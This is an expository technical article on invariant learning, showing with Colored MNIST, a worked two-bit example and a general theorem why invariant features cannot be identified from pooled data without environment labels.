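# Why invariant features cannot be identified from training data alone

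## Learning from several environments: the problem and its terms

Invariant learning is a branch of statistics and machine learning that studies how to find features whose relation to a label stays the same when the conditions of data collection change. In its standard test case, a program sorts images of red or green handwritten digits into two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. In the training images, both shape and colour predict a digit's class, but colour predicts it better. In later images the link between colour and class may weaken or reverse, and a program that relies on colour will then fail. The question is whether anything in the training images identifies shape as the feature to use.

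A person immediately picks shape because they know what digits are. A learning algorithm has only images and labels, and a task in which colour matters and the digits' shape is incidental can produce much the same data.

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) began this line of work with a procedure that tests which sets of variables keep a stable relation to a target across experiments. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) extended the idea to images and neural networks and introduced the coloured-digit task. Both methods need a record of which experiment or collection each example came from. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) examined what is still possible without that record.

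### Environments and pooled data

Let $X$ be the input, such as an image, and $Y$ the label. Their joint distribution $P(X, Y)$ gives the probability of every combination of input and label. A learner with unlimited input–label pairs drawn independently from one source could learn this distribution and nothing more.

An environment is a condition of data collection with its own joint distribution $P_e(X, Y)$. Slavutsky and Blei (2026), in *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling*, give hospitals and scanners as examples from medical imaging, laboratories and batches from biology, and countries and time periods from social science. The environment label is the record of which environment an example came from. Mix the examples together, throw the environment labels away, and the result is pooled data, whose distribution is a weighted sum:

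$$P(X, Y) = \sum_e a_e \, P_e(X, Y), \qquad a_e > 0, \quad \sum_e a_e = 1.$$

The weight $a_e$ is the share of examples that environment $e$ contributed. Different sets of environments can give the same pooled average, so we can't recover the environments from the average alone. If colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one half of the data and 90% in the other, the pooled figure is 85%. Two halves at 70% and 100% also give 85%, as does a single environment at 85%.

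Researchers often pool data from different environments just out of habit. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the original NIST handwriting collection came from different writers under different conditions, and that the makers of MNIST, the popular benchmark derived from it, deliberately shuffled the writers so that the training and test sets would resemble each other. In other cases, no usable record of the environments ever existed. *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (Diaz, Golland and colleagues, 2026) describes explicit environment labels as rare in medical imaging datasets.

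A spurious feature predicts the label in training, but its relation to the label changes between environments. The medical centre that a pathology slide came from can be such a feature. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, a 2025 evaluation of ten publicly available pathology models, found that all ten strongly encode the centre through staining and other local differences. The centre was easier to predict from the models' representations than the cancer type was. Images of other classes from the same centre typically caused the errors made by cancer classifiers built on these representations.

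### Direct causes and stable predictors

Most of the theory assumes a structural causal model: a set of equations, one for each variable, giving that variable as a function of its direct causes and an independent noise term. An intervention replaces one or more of the equations and leaves the rest alone. Different environments are then different interventions on one underlying model. Arjovsky and colleagues use this small example:

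$$X_1 \leftarrow \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2), \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2), \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + \mathcal{N}(0, 1).$$

Here $X_1$ is a cause of $Y$, $X_2$ is an effect of $Y$, and the variance $\sigma^2$ differs between environments. A least-squares regression of $Y$ on $X_1$ has coefficient 1 for every $\sigma^2$. A regression on $X_2$ has coefficient $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2 + \tfrac{1}{2})$, which changes with the environment. A regression on both variables has coefficients $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ on $X_1$ and $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$ on $X_2$. At $\sigma^2 = 10$ these are about 0.09 and 0.91, so the regression with the best fit relies mostly on the variable whose relation to $Y$ is unstable.

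"Invariant feature" has two meanings in this literature, and they are easy to run together. In the causal reading, an invariant feature is a direct cause of $Y$. Lin and colleagues adopt this reading while conceding that no single definition is in common use. The statistical reading does not mention causes. Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, call a set $S$ of features invariant if $P(Y \mid X_S)$, the distribution of the label given those features, is the same in every environment. (The example above needs a weaker version, because the noise in $Y$ varies: only the mean of $Y$ given $X_1$ is stable.)

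Peters and colleagues linked the two readings by showing that the full set of direct causes is invariant in the statistical sense, provided that no environment interferes with the equation for $Y$. But an invariant set need not be the set of direct causes. Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, notes that adding a variable that is not an effect of $Y$ to the full set of direct causes does not change $P(Y \mid X_S)$, so the larger set is invariant too. An invariant set can also include effects of $Y$ that no environment disturbs. Pfister, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression*, introduced the term "stable blanket" for a set that includes such effects. It contains the direct causes of $Y$, the direct effects of $Y$ that no intervention affects, either directly or through another effect of $Y$, and the other direct causes of those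 effects. Kühne and colleagues proved that predicting from the stable blanket has a risk at least as low as predicting from the direct causes, in every environment the model allows.

The statistical reading is therefore the better choice for someone who only wants good predictions, but not for someone who wants to know how $Y$ comes about. Zhang, Shen and Zhang (2026) warn in *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* that downstream readouts in a biological system can look perfectly stable without being part of the mechanism under study.

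The coloured digits show that a stable predictor need not be a direct cause of the label. In the construction by Arjovsky and colleagues, the label depends on the digit, so shape is a cause of the label. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) studies a simplified version with one bit for shape and one for colour, in which the label comes first and generates both. With balanced classes, the two constructions give identical distributions in every environment of the benchmark, so shape is a stable predictor in both, even though it directly causes the label only in the first.

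A direct cause can also be unstable. Slavutsky and Blei give the example of diagnosing pneumonia from chest X-rays. If hospitals apply different diagnostic criteria, the same pathology leads to different labels, so $P(Y \mid \text{pathology})$ varies with the hospital. The environment then acts on $Y$ directly, which the result of Peters and colleagues excludes.

This ambiguity matters little for the impossibility result. In the pair of causal processes that Lin and colleagues use to show the result, the direct cause of the label is also the only single feature with a stable relation to the label.

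### The goal: smallest worst-case risk

Let $R^e(f)$ be the risk of a predictor $f$ in environment $e$, meaning its expected loss there. Arjovsky and colleagues state the goal as finding the $f$ that minimises

$$R^{\mathrm{OOD}}(f) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}} R^e(f),$$

where OOD stands for out-of-distribution and $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}$ contains every environment that could arise, including those that nobody has observed. The training environments $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}$ are a small part of it. In the example with $X_1$ and $X_2$, some environment in $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}$ may replace the equation for $X_2$ by a constant of a million, or of any other size. A linear predictor with any weight on $X_2$ then has unbounded worst-case risk, and the rule $\hat{Y} = X_1$ is the only one left with a finite value.

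This match between invariance and worst-case risk depends on how strong the possible interventions are. Kühne and colleagues give a counterexample in which the label is a fair coin flip. A feature $X_1$ copies the label exactly when a second feature $X_2$ is 0, and copies it with error probability $p < \tfrac{1}{2}$ when $X_2$ is 1. Environments differ only in the equation for $X_2$. The stable blanket is empty here, so the corresponding predictor always predicts $\tfrac{1}{2}$ and has a squared error of $\tfrac{1}{4}$. But $X_1$ is informative in every environment, and a predictor that uses it has a squared error of at most $p(1-p)$ in all of them, which is less than $\tfrac{1}{4}$. Invariance is therefore an imperfect means to low worst-case risk. Slavutsky and Blei instead minimise average risk over new environments.

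### Colored MNIST and two training rules

The coloured-digit task, Colored MNIST, has a simple recipe. Take a greyscale MNIST image and give it a preliminary label, 0 for digits 0 to 4 and 1 for digits 5 to 9. Flip that label with probability 0.25 to get the final label $Y$. Then choose a colour bit by flipping $Y$ with a probability that depends on the environment (0.2, 0.1 or 0.9), and colour the digit red if the bit is 1 and green if it is 0. The rates of agreement with the final label are these:

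| Environment | Shape agrees with label | Colour agrees with label |
|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 75% | 80% |
| Training 2 | 75% | 90% |
| Test | 75% | 10% |

The label noise makes the task hard. Without it, shape would predict the label perfectly, and using colour would not improve a learner's predictions.

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is ordinary training, which chooses the predictor with the lowest average loss on the pooled data. With equal shares from the two training environments, colour agrees with the label 85% of the time and shape 75%. When the two indicate different classes, colour is right in about 65% of cases. The best classifier for the pooled data therefore always predicts the class indicated by colour, and it is wrong 90% of the time in the test environment. Kamath and colleagues also calculate the loss, coding the labels as $\pm 1$ and using half the squared error.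 The ERM predictor has a test loss of 0.985, compared with 0.5 for a predictor that always outputs zero and 0.375 for one that uses shape alone.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) splits the predictor into a representation $\Phi$, which turns the input into features, and a classifier $w$ on top of it. In its original constrained form the objective is

$$\min_{\Phi, \, w} \; \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad R^e(w \circ \Phi) \le R^e(v \circ \Phi) \;\text{ for every classifier } v \text{ and every training environment } e.$$

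Minimizing the sum favors good predictions. The constraint requires a single classifier on top of $\Phi$ to be optimal in each training environment separately. For squared error or cross-entropy, this means that the mean of $Y$ given $\Phi(X)$ must be equal across environments wherever their representations overlap.

We can check the constraint by hand on Colored MNIST. If $\Phi$ keeps only colour, the best classifier assigns 80% probability to the class that colour indicates in one training environment and 90% in the other. No single $w$ is optimal in both, so the constraint excludes this $\Phi$. It excludes a $\Phi$ that keeps both shape and colour for the same reason. If $\Phi$ keeps only shape, the best classifier assigns 75% probability to the class that shape indicates in both environments, so the constraint holds. It also holds if $\Phi$ discards everything, because the classes are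 balanced in every environment. The loss is then higher, however, so minimising the summed loss selects shape.

Arjovsky and colleagues trained small neural networks with both rules, replacing IRM's hard constraint with a penalty. ERM had an accuracy of 87.4% in the training environments and 17.1% at test. IRM had 70.8% in training and 66.9% at test, not far below the 75% that an ideal shape-only classifier would get.

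IRM requires more information than ERM, and this difference is central to whether invariant features can be identified from training data alone. ERM needs only the pooled distribution, while IRM needs the risk $R^e$ for each environment separately, and therefore the environment labels.

### Identifiability and shortage of data

A quantity is identifiable if the distribution the learner observes and the stated assumptions together determine it uniquely. Basse and Bojinov (2020), in *A general theory of identification*, trace the word to the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who in 1949 distinguished the problems caused by finite samples from the limits on "inference even from an infinite number of observations".

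Their general definition has three parts: a set of possible worlds that the assumptions allow, a function that takes each world to what the investigator observes, and a function that takes each world to the quantity the investigator wants to know. The quantity is identifiable if any two worlds that agree on the observation also agree on the quantity. Suppose someone observes that the square of a number is 4. The number may be 2 or −2, and measuring the square more precisely does not help. Assuming that the number is positive makes it identifiable, because this removes the world in which the number is −2.

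In the learning problem, a possible world is a structural causal model together with its environments and their weights $a_e$, and the goal is to identify the set of invariant features. If the data include environment labels, we observe the distribution $P_e(X, Y)$ for each environment. *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) uses this setup for the related problem of finding a causal graph, which is identifiable if the observed distributions determine it uniquely. Without environment labels, we observe only the weighted sum of these distributions, $P(X, Y)$. Identification then fails if two possible worlds have the same sum but different invariant features.

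Shortage of data is a separate problem from non-identification, and it can be severe even where identification holds. In Patel's simulations, two natural designs for a statistical test of invariance wrongly rejected invariant sets 49% and 100% of the time, when the intended rate was 5%. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), a study of models of choice, makes the same distinction. It reports that doubling one block of the data cut the error in one estimated parameter by about 27%, a gain that no identifiability argument could have predicted. Better tests and larger samples are the remedy for these problems, but they don't help when the observed distribution does not determine the quantity of interest.

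Lin and colleagues proved that the pooled distribution $P(X, Y)$ alone does not identify the invariant features, because a different causal process with different invariant features can produce the same distribution. An algorithm given only pooled input–label pairs therefore cannot identify the correct features for both processes, however many pairs it receives.

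## Two causal processes with one joint distribution: a worked example

Lin and colleagues use an example with two binary features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and a binary label $Y$. $X_1$ can be thought of as the shape of a digit and $X_2$ as its colour. Half of the training data come from each of two environments, and the environment labels were not kept.

In process 1, the shape $X_1$ causes the label $Y$. $X_1$ is a fair coin flip, and $Y$ is set to $X_1$ with probability 0.75 and to the opposite value otherwise. The color $X_2$ is then set to $Y$ with probability 0.8 in environment 1 and 0.9 in environment 2, and to the opposite value otherwise. This is Colored MNIST with each image reduced to two bits.

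In process 2, colour causes the label. $X_2$ is the fair coin flip, and $Y$ copies it with probability 0.85. $X_1$ then copies $Y$ with probability 0.8 in environment 1 and 0.7 in environment 2. Data like this would arise if someone sorted cards by ink colour, put 15% of them in the wrong pile, and then wrote a digit on each card to suit its pile.

A feature's agreement rate is the probability that it equals the label. The invariant feature's agreement rate is the same in every environment (75% for $X_1$ in process 1, 85% for $X_2$ in process 2), while the spurious feature's rate changes with the environment. In both processes the two copying errors are independent, so the probability of each outcome is a product. For example, "both match" has probability $0.75 \times 0.80 = 0.60$ in environment 1 of process 1.

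| | Both match $Y$ | Only $X_1$ matches | Only $X_2$ matches | Neither matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process 1, environment 1 | 0.6000 | 0.1500 | 0.2000 | 0.0500 |
| Process 1, environment 2 | 0.6750 | 0.0750 | 0.2250 | 0.0250 |
| **Process 1, pooled** | **0.6375** | **0.1125** | **0.2125** | **0.0375** |
| Process 2, environment 1 | 0.6800 | 0.1200 | 0.1700 | 0.0300 |
| Process 2, environment 2 | 0.5950 | 0.1050 | 0.2550 | 0.0450 |
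| **Process 2, pooled** | **0.6375** | **0.1125** | **0.2125** | **0.0375** |

No two of the four environments have the same distribution, but the two pooled rows are exactly equal. These rows determine the whole joint distribution, because the label is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the chance of a match does not depend on the label. Each number in a pooled row therefore splits evenly between two of the eight combinations of $X_1$, $X_2$ and $Y$. For example, the probability that all three equal 1 is 0.31875 under either process.

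### Why pooling hides the difference

Within each environment, the two features are independent given the label. In process 1, $X_2$ depends only on $Y$ and fresh noise, so once we know $Y$, $X_1$ gives no further information about $X_2$. The same holds in process 2 with the features exchanged.

Write $r_e$ for the agreement rate of $X_1$ in environment $e$ and $s_e$ for that of $X_2$. The probability that both match is $r_e s_e$ in each environment, and pooling averages these products with the weights $a_e$:

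$$\sum_e a_e \, r_e s_e = \bar{r}\,\bar{s} + \mathrm{Cov}(r_e, s_e),$$

where $\bar{r}$ and $\bar{s}$ are the weighted averages of the two rates, and the covariance is taken across environments. If either rate is constant, the covariance is zero and the pooled probability is just $\bar{r}\,\bar{s}$. The other three columns factor in the same way. The pooled table therefore contains two numbers, $\bar{r} = 0.75$ and $\bar{s} = 0.85$, and no trace of which rate was constant and which was an average.

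If both rates vary, the pooled table may change. Suppose $X_1$ agrees with the label 70% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other, while the rate for $X_2$ goes from 80% to 90%. The average rates are still 75% and 85%, but both features now match the label in 64% of the pooled data instead of 63.75%. This difference disappears with four equally common environments, one for each combination of the two rates for $X_1$ and the two for $X_2$. The rates then have zero covariance, and the pooled table is the same as the original, although neither feature is stable.

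Nothing depends on the particular values 75% and 85%. Take any two average rates $\bar{r}$ and $\bar{s}$ strictly between 0 and 1, and a small number $d$. The same pooled table then has at least these readings:

- $X_1$ agrees at rate $\bar{r}$ everywhere, and $X_2$ agrees at rate $\bar{s} - d$ in half the data and $\bar{s} + d$ in the other half.
- $X_2$ agrees at rate $\bar{s}$ everywhere, and $X_1$ agrees at rate $\bar{r} - d$ in half the data and $\bar{r} + d$ in the other half.
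- Nothing varies, and all the data come from what is in effect a single environment.

(A rate of exactly 0 or 1 is an exception, because an average of 0 or 1 requires that same rate in every training environment.) The two rates may even be equal. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2023) uses this case to make the same point about graph data.

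In the third reading, both features are stable throughout training, so environment labels would not help either. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) proved a similar result in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* for Gaussian data in which the spurious features are multiples of the label plus noise. If the multiples are the same in every environment, the invariant features cannot be identified, however large the sample.

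### The same ambiguity in causal graphs

With an arrow drawn from each cause to its effect, process 1 is $X_1 \to Y \to X_2$ and process 2 is $X_2 \to Y \to X_1$. The version that Kamath and colleagues study, where the label comes first, is $X_1 \leftarrow Y \to X_2$. Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, gave a graphical criterion for when two causal models are equivalent. *Algebraic implicitization techniques in the graphical models program* (2026) states this criterion in its usual form: two graphs without cycles imply the same conditional independences exactly when they have the same skeleton and the same v-structures. The skeleton is the graph with the arrowheads removed. A v-structure is a place where two arrows meet at one variable and no arrow links the variables they come from.

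All three graphs have the skeleton $X_1 - Y - X_2$ and no v-structure. The only independence they imply is between $X_1$ and $X_2$ given $Y$, which holds in the pooled table. So the data don't determine the direction of the arrows, and therefore don't determine which variables are direct causes of $Y$.

The graph $X_1 \to Y \leftarrow X_2$ does have a v-structure, and in a single environment it would make the two features independent. In the pooled table they take the same value 67.5% of the time, which would rule out the graph if there were only one environment. With hidden environments, the graph can still produce the pooled table. Suppose each feature independently equals 1 with probability of about 0.796 in one environment and 0.204 in the other, and $Y$ depends on both features as in the pooled table. The pooled distribution is again the same. Here $X_1$ and $X_2$ are both direct causes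 of $Y$, so the pooled data do not determine even the number of invariant features.

### The same input gives the same output

Any algorithm given $n$ input-label pairs, drawn independently from the pooled data, produces an output that depends only on those pairs. This is true whether it trains a network, clusters the examples, or guesses a division into environments and looks for features that are stable across them. The pairs have the same distribution under both processes, so the output does too.

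The correct answer, however, is $X_1$ under process 1 and $X_2$ under process 2. An algorithm that selects only one of the features is therefore wrong about one of the processes, and an algorithm that selects both is wrong about both processes because it includes the spurious feature each time. Lin and colleagues draw this conclusion from the example, then extend it to a general theorem.

Randomising the algorithm doesn't solve the problem. Suppose it answers $X_1$ with probability $q_1$ and $X_2$ with probability $q_2$. These probabilities are the same under both processes and add up to at most 1, so at least one of them is no greater than ½. The algorithm is therefore wrong at least half the time under at least one process. Its worst-case error rate is no lower than that of ignoring the data and tossing a fair coin.

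Statisticians know this style of argument as Le Cam's two-point method. In the form given in *On Bayes Risk Lower Bounds* (2014), the average error in deciding between two equally likely hypotheses is at least

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \mathrm{TV}\right),$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any one event. Identical distributions have a distance of 0, which gives the error of ½ again.

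The method usually deals with distributions that differ slightly. *Sample complexity of weak-signal latent-variable models* (2026), for example, applies it to pairs of parameter values that are far apart but produce nearly indistinguishable observations. More data helps in such cases because small differences accumulate over many observations. If one process gave $X_1$ a pooled agreement rate of 75% and the other gave it 76%, about 7,500 examples would make the gap twice the standard error of the measured rate. The gap between the two processes here is zero, so a larger sample would not help distinguish them.

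A Bayesian learner, which starts with a probability for each process and updates it on the data, can't distinguish the two processes either. Every possible dataset is equally probable under both, so the update leaves the odds unchanged. If the learner starts by assigning process 1 a probability of 90%, it will still assign 90% after a billion examples.

Process 2 may well be an odd account of handwritten digits, and 90% may if anything be too low. But people judge this from what they know about digits and ink, and none of that knowledge is in the joint distribution. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ were the activity of two little-studied genes, nobody would have grounds for calling either process odder than the other. Lin and colleagues accordingly say that a method without environment labels must rely on an extra assumption, which may be implicit in the algorithm, the model or the data.

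### What a wrong choice costs

On the pooled data, a rule that always predicts $X_1$ is right 75% of the time and a rule that always predicts $X_2$ is right 85% of the time, whichever process is at work. Now let the spurious feature's agreement rate fall to 10% in a new environment, as it does in the Colored MNIST test. The accuracies there are:

| Rule | Process 1 ($X_2$ is spurious) | Process 2 ($X_1$ is spurious) |
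|---|---|---|
| Predict $X_1$ | 75% | 10% |
| Predict $X_2$ | 10% | 85% |

The wrong choice is much worse than guessing, and this can't be seen from the training accuracies. The compromise of following the two features when they agree and tossing a coin when they don't is also worse than guessing in the new environment, with an accuracy of 42.5% under process 1 and 47.5% under process 2, even though it gets 80% on the pooled data.

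Kamath and colleagues calculated the ERM predictor for this table, with the label coded as $\pm 1$ and squared error as the loss. It outputs $\pm 0.889$ when the features agree and $\pm 0.308$ when they disagree, always with the sign of $X_2$. This predictor is wrong 90% of the time on the Colored MNIST test. Under process 2 it would be right 85% of the time and might be mistaken for a success of invariant learning. But ERM has only picked the feature with the higher average rate, which in process 2 happens to be the stable one.

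Even there, the spurious feature increases the loss. If we measure loss as Kamath and colleagues do, as half the squared error, the ERM predictor has a loss of about 0.44 in the new environment of process 2, compared with 0.255 for the best predictor based on $X_2$ alone. Most of the difference comes from cases in which $X_2$ is right and $X_1$ is wrong. These now make up 76.5% of the data, and in all of them the output has the correct sign but a magnitude of only 0.308.

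### The best possible guarantee

The minimax calculation below is an addition to Lin and colleagues' example. It finds the rule with the highest worst-case accuracy across both processes and every spurious agreement rate from 0 to 1, and how much accuracy that rule guarantees.

A rule predicts $Y$ from $X_1$ and $X_2$, possibly with some randomness. Let $q$ be the probability that its prediction equals $X_1$ when the features disagree. If this probability differs between the two kinds of disagreement, let $q$ be the average, since both kinds are equally common. Two new environments are enough to limit how well the rule can predict $Y$.

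The first belongs to process 1 and has a spurious rate of 25%. Both features match the label with probability $0.75 \times 0.25 = 0.1875$, and neither matches with probability $0.25 \times 0.75 = 0.1875$. When the features agree, their shared value is therefore as likely to be wrong as right, and the rule gains 0.1875 from these cases whatever it predicts. When they disagree, $X_1$ is right with probability 0.5625 and $X_2$ with probability 0.0625. The accuracy of the rule is

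$$0.1875 + 0.5625\,q + 0.0625\,(1-q) = 0.25 + 0.5\,q.$$

The second environment belongs to process 2 and has a spurious rate of 15%. Here the shared value is again uninformative, with a probability of 0.1275 for "both match" and for "neither matches". The accuracy is

$$0.1275 + 0.0225\,q + 0.7225\,(1-q) = 0.85 - 0.7\,q.$$

The first expression exceeds 0.5 only if $q$ is greater than ½, and the second only if $q$ is less than ½. No rule can satisfy both conditions, so no rule guarantees more than 50%. Guessing by a fair coin flip achieves 50% in every environment, so 50% is the best possible guarantee. The same limit applies to an algorithm that learns from pooled data, because it learns the same rule, or the same random mixture of rules, under both processes.

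Someone who knew which process generated the data could use the invariant feature to guarantee 75% accuracy under process 1 or 85% under process 2. Without that knowledge, the guaranteed accuracy is 25 or 35 percentage points lower, and none of the predictive information in the pooled data raises it.

The limit depends on allowing every spurious rate. If we knew in advance that the rate would be exactly 10%, we could do slightly better than a coin flip. At that rate, when the two features agree, they are more often both wrong than both right under either process. A rule that predicts the opposite of their shared value when they agree, and follows $X_1$ in about 46% of disagreements, is about 55% accurate under both processes.

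### Restoring the environment labels

Now suppose that each example comes with its environment label. We can measure the agreement rates separately in each environment:

| | $X_1$, environment 1 | $X_1$, environment 2 | $X_2$, environment 1 | $X_2$, environment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process 1 | 75% | 75% | 80% | 90% |
| Process 2 | 80% | 70% | 85% | 85% |

The learner can now tell the two processes apart because it observes the distribution in each environment, not just the average that the processes share. Under process 1, only $X_1$ is right at the same rate in both environments, and under process 2, only $X_2$ is. Using both features together also fails the test, because their joint relation to the label changes between environments. In process 1, when the features disagree, $X_1$ is right 43% of the time in environment 1 and 25% of the time in environment 2.

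A few hundred labelled examples give useful evidence about which process generated the data, while even an infinite pooled sample gives none. With about 100 examples from each environment, the gap between 80% and 90% in process 1 is twice its standard error. The gap between 80% and 70% in process 2 reaches that level with about 150 from each.

The particular rates don't matter either. Kamath and colleagues proved that, in this family of two-bit environments, any two distinct environments determine the full set of invariant predictors if their distributions are known exactly. Lin and colleagues note that IRM picks $X_1$ under process 1 and $X_2$ under process 2 when given the environment labels, and they confirm this on an image version of the example.

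As on Colored MNIST, the empty set of features also passes the invariance test under both processes, and IRM rejects it only because its loss is higher.

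## The general theorem and its proof

The ambiguity extends beyond two-bit data. Lin and colleagues proved that for practically any process that generates inputs and labels, there is another with different invariant features and the same pooled distribution.

In this setting, each example has invariant features $X_v$, which are the direct causes of the label, and spurious features $X_s$. The label is $Y = g(X_v, \varepsilon)$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ is independent of $X_v$. The learner sees only the input $X = q(X_v, X_s)$, where the function $q$ scrambles the features but never maps two different sets of features to the same input. For example, an image's pixels are a scrambled record of shape and colour.

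Theorem 1 concerns the pooled distribution $P(X, Y)$ of any such process. There is always a second process, with direct causes $X_v'$ and pooled distribution $P'$, for which

$$X_v' \neq X_v, \qquad X_v' \cap X_s \neq \emptyset, \qquad P'(X, Y) = P(X, Y).$$

The second process has a different set of direct causes, including at least one spurious feature of the first process, but its pooled data look exactly the same. So no dataset covered by the theorem is enough to identify the direct causes.

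### Building the second process

The proof relies on a standard way of simulating random variables. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that $Y \le y$, and let $\eta$ be a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Define $F^{-1}(\eta)$ as the smallest $y$ for which $F(y) \ge \eta$. Then $F^{-1}(\eta) \le y$ exactly when $\eta \le F(y)$, which happens with probability $F(y)$, so $F^{-1}(\eta)$ has the same distribution as $Y$. This works for both discrete and continuous variables.

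Suppose first that there is one invariant feature and one spurious feature. The second process has three steps:

1. Draw $X_s$ from its pooled distribution and make it the new cause, $X_v' = X_s$.
2. Draw uniform noise $\eta_1$, independent of $X_s$, and set the label to $Y' = F^{-1}_{Y \mid X_s}(\eta_1)$.
3. Draw fresh uniform noise $\eta_2$ and generate the old cause from the label and the new cause, $X_s' = F^{-1}_{X_v \mid Y, X_s}(\eta_2)$.

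The joint distribution is the product of the three steps:

$$P(X_s)\, P(Y \mid X_s)\, P(X_v \mid Y, X_s) = P(X_v, X_s, Y).$$

This is the chain rule of probability, which holds for any variables in any order. Feeding the two features into $q$ in their original positions then gives the same inputs $X$.

Pooling matters in step 2 because $P(Y \mid X_s)$ is an average over the environments, and the second process uses this average as a fixed mechanism.

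When there are several invariant features, Lin and colleagues exchange only one of them, $X_v^{(j)}$, for $X_s$. They keep the remaining causes $X_v^{(-j)}$ and let $X_v' = (X_v^{(-j)}, X_s)$ generate the label. The label and these new causes then generate $X_v^{(j)}$, which must be drawn from $P(X_v^{(j)} \mid Y, X_v^{(-j)}, X_s)$. The printed formula omits $X_v^{(-j)}$ from the condition, apparently by mistake, and without it the old causes could lose their correlations with one another. Partial causal knowledge may therefore not be enough. Even a learner who knew all the true causes but one could not tell from the data whether the missing cause was $X_v^{(j)}$ or $X_s$.

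The theorem's only stated condition is $P(X_s, Y) \neq 0$, but the construction more specifically needs $X_s$ to help predict $Y$ in the pooled data, given any causes that the second process keeps. Otherwise the function in step 2 ignores $X_s$, so $X_s$ is called a cause but has no effect on $Y$. Peters, Mooij and colleagues (2013), in *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models*, call the corresponding requirement on a causal graph causal minimality. Colour would fail this requirement if it agreed with the label 20% of the time in one half of the data and 80% in the other, because the pooled agreement would be 50%.

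### Giving the second process its environments

Applying the recipe to process 1 of the two-bit example makes colour the cause. The resulting process matches process 2, except that shape's agreement rate is 75% throughout. Nothing varies in the new process, so shape is not spurious.

Lin and colleagues' published proof ends here, but it leaves an objection unanswered. A learner may have information that its data came from several environments and that some feature's relation to the label changed between them. That information would rule out a second process in which nothing changes. The following step, which is not in the published proof, answers this objection.

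Leave steps 1 and 2 alone and split step 3 into two equally common environments, "+" and "−", with

$$P_{\pm}(x_v \mid y, x_s) = P(x_v \mid y, x_s)\,\bigl(1 \pm h(x_v, y, x_s)\bigr).$$

The function $h$ must lie between −1 and 1 so that no probability is negative. For each $y$ and $x_s$, its average over $x_v$, weighted by $P(x_v \mid y, x_s)$, must be zero so that the probabilities still add up to 1. Pooling the two halves cancels the $h$ terms and gives back the original distribution. $P(Y \mid X_s)$ is the same in both environments, so $X_s$ is invariant. If the environments have unequal shares $a$ and $1-a$, the same argument holds with the factors $1 + (1-a)h$ and $1 - ah$.

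In the two-bit example, let $h$ be $1/15$ when shape matches the label and $-1/5$ when it doesn't. The weighted average of $h$ is $0.75/15 - 0.25/5 = 0$. Shape's agreement rate is $0.75 \times 16/15 = 80\%$ in one environment and $0.75 \times 14/15 = 70\%$ in the other, which gives process 2.

A poorly chosen $h$ can leave the old cause stable, because its effects at different values of $X_s$ may cancel. One safe choice is to change only the examples with a particular label $y_0$. Set $h$ to zero for all other labels, and for $y_0$ use

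$$h(x_v, y_0, x_s) = c\,\bigl(\varphi(x_v) - \mathrm{E}[\varphi(X_v) \mid y_0, x_s]\bigr),$$

where $\varphi$ is any bounded function that still varies once $y_0$ and $x_s$ are fixed, and $c$ is a small positive number. Examples labelled $y_0$ then have a higher average $\varphi(X_v)$ in one environment than in the other, so some values of $X_v$ become more or less common among them. For any other label $y$, the joint probability of $y$ and $x_v$ stays the same. The ratio $P(y \mid x_v) = P(y, x_v)/P(x_v)$ therefore changes wherever $P(x_v)$ does, provided that $x_v$ leaves another label possible. (For a continuous label, a range of values takes the place of $y_0$.)

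The step fails if $Y$ and $X_s$ together determine $X_v$. All the probability in step 3 is then on one value of $X_v$, so $h$ can average to zero only if it is zero at that value. The clearest case is a label that always equals $X_v$, which is the two-bit exception where the agreement rate is exactly 1. The learner would know that $X_v$ was stable in training, but not whether $X_v$ caused the label or the label caused $X_v$.

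Any label noise brings the ambiguity back, but if there is only a little noise, the rate at which shape agrees with the label can't vary much within the training data. If shape agreed with the label 99% of the time overall, the rates in two equal halves of the data could differ by at most two percentage points (98% and 100%). This doesn't limit how far the rate might move in a new environment.

### Related results in neighbouring fields

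Lin and colleagues compare their theorem with known results on causal discovery, independent component analysis and disentangled representations. All of these results depend on the fact that one distribution can be described in several ways.

Causal discovery is the attempt to find a causal graph from data. The basic obstacle, which Qiao, Cai and colleagues (2026) state in *CDFM* for two variables, is that any joint distribution can come from a structural causal model in which the first variable causes the second, and also from one in which the second causes the first. *Entropic Causal Inference* (2016) proves this for discrete variables, and *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (2014) proves it for variables with a positive density, using a conditional distribution function as Lin and colleagues do. Peters, Mooij and colleagues proved a version for any number of variables,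 which says that if a distribution has all the conditional independences that a graph implies, some structural causal model with that graph generates it. A graph with an arrow between every pair of variables implies no independences, so it fits every distribution. For $X_1$, $X_2$ and $Y$ there are six such graphs without cycles, one for each ordering, and the direct causes of $Y$ are the variables that come before it. Lin and colleagues' construction uses the ordering $X_s, Y, X_v$, but their question also involves environments.

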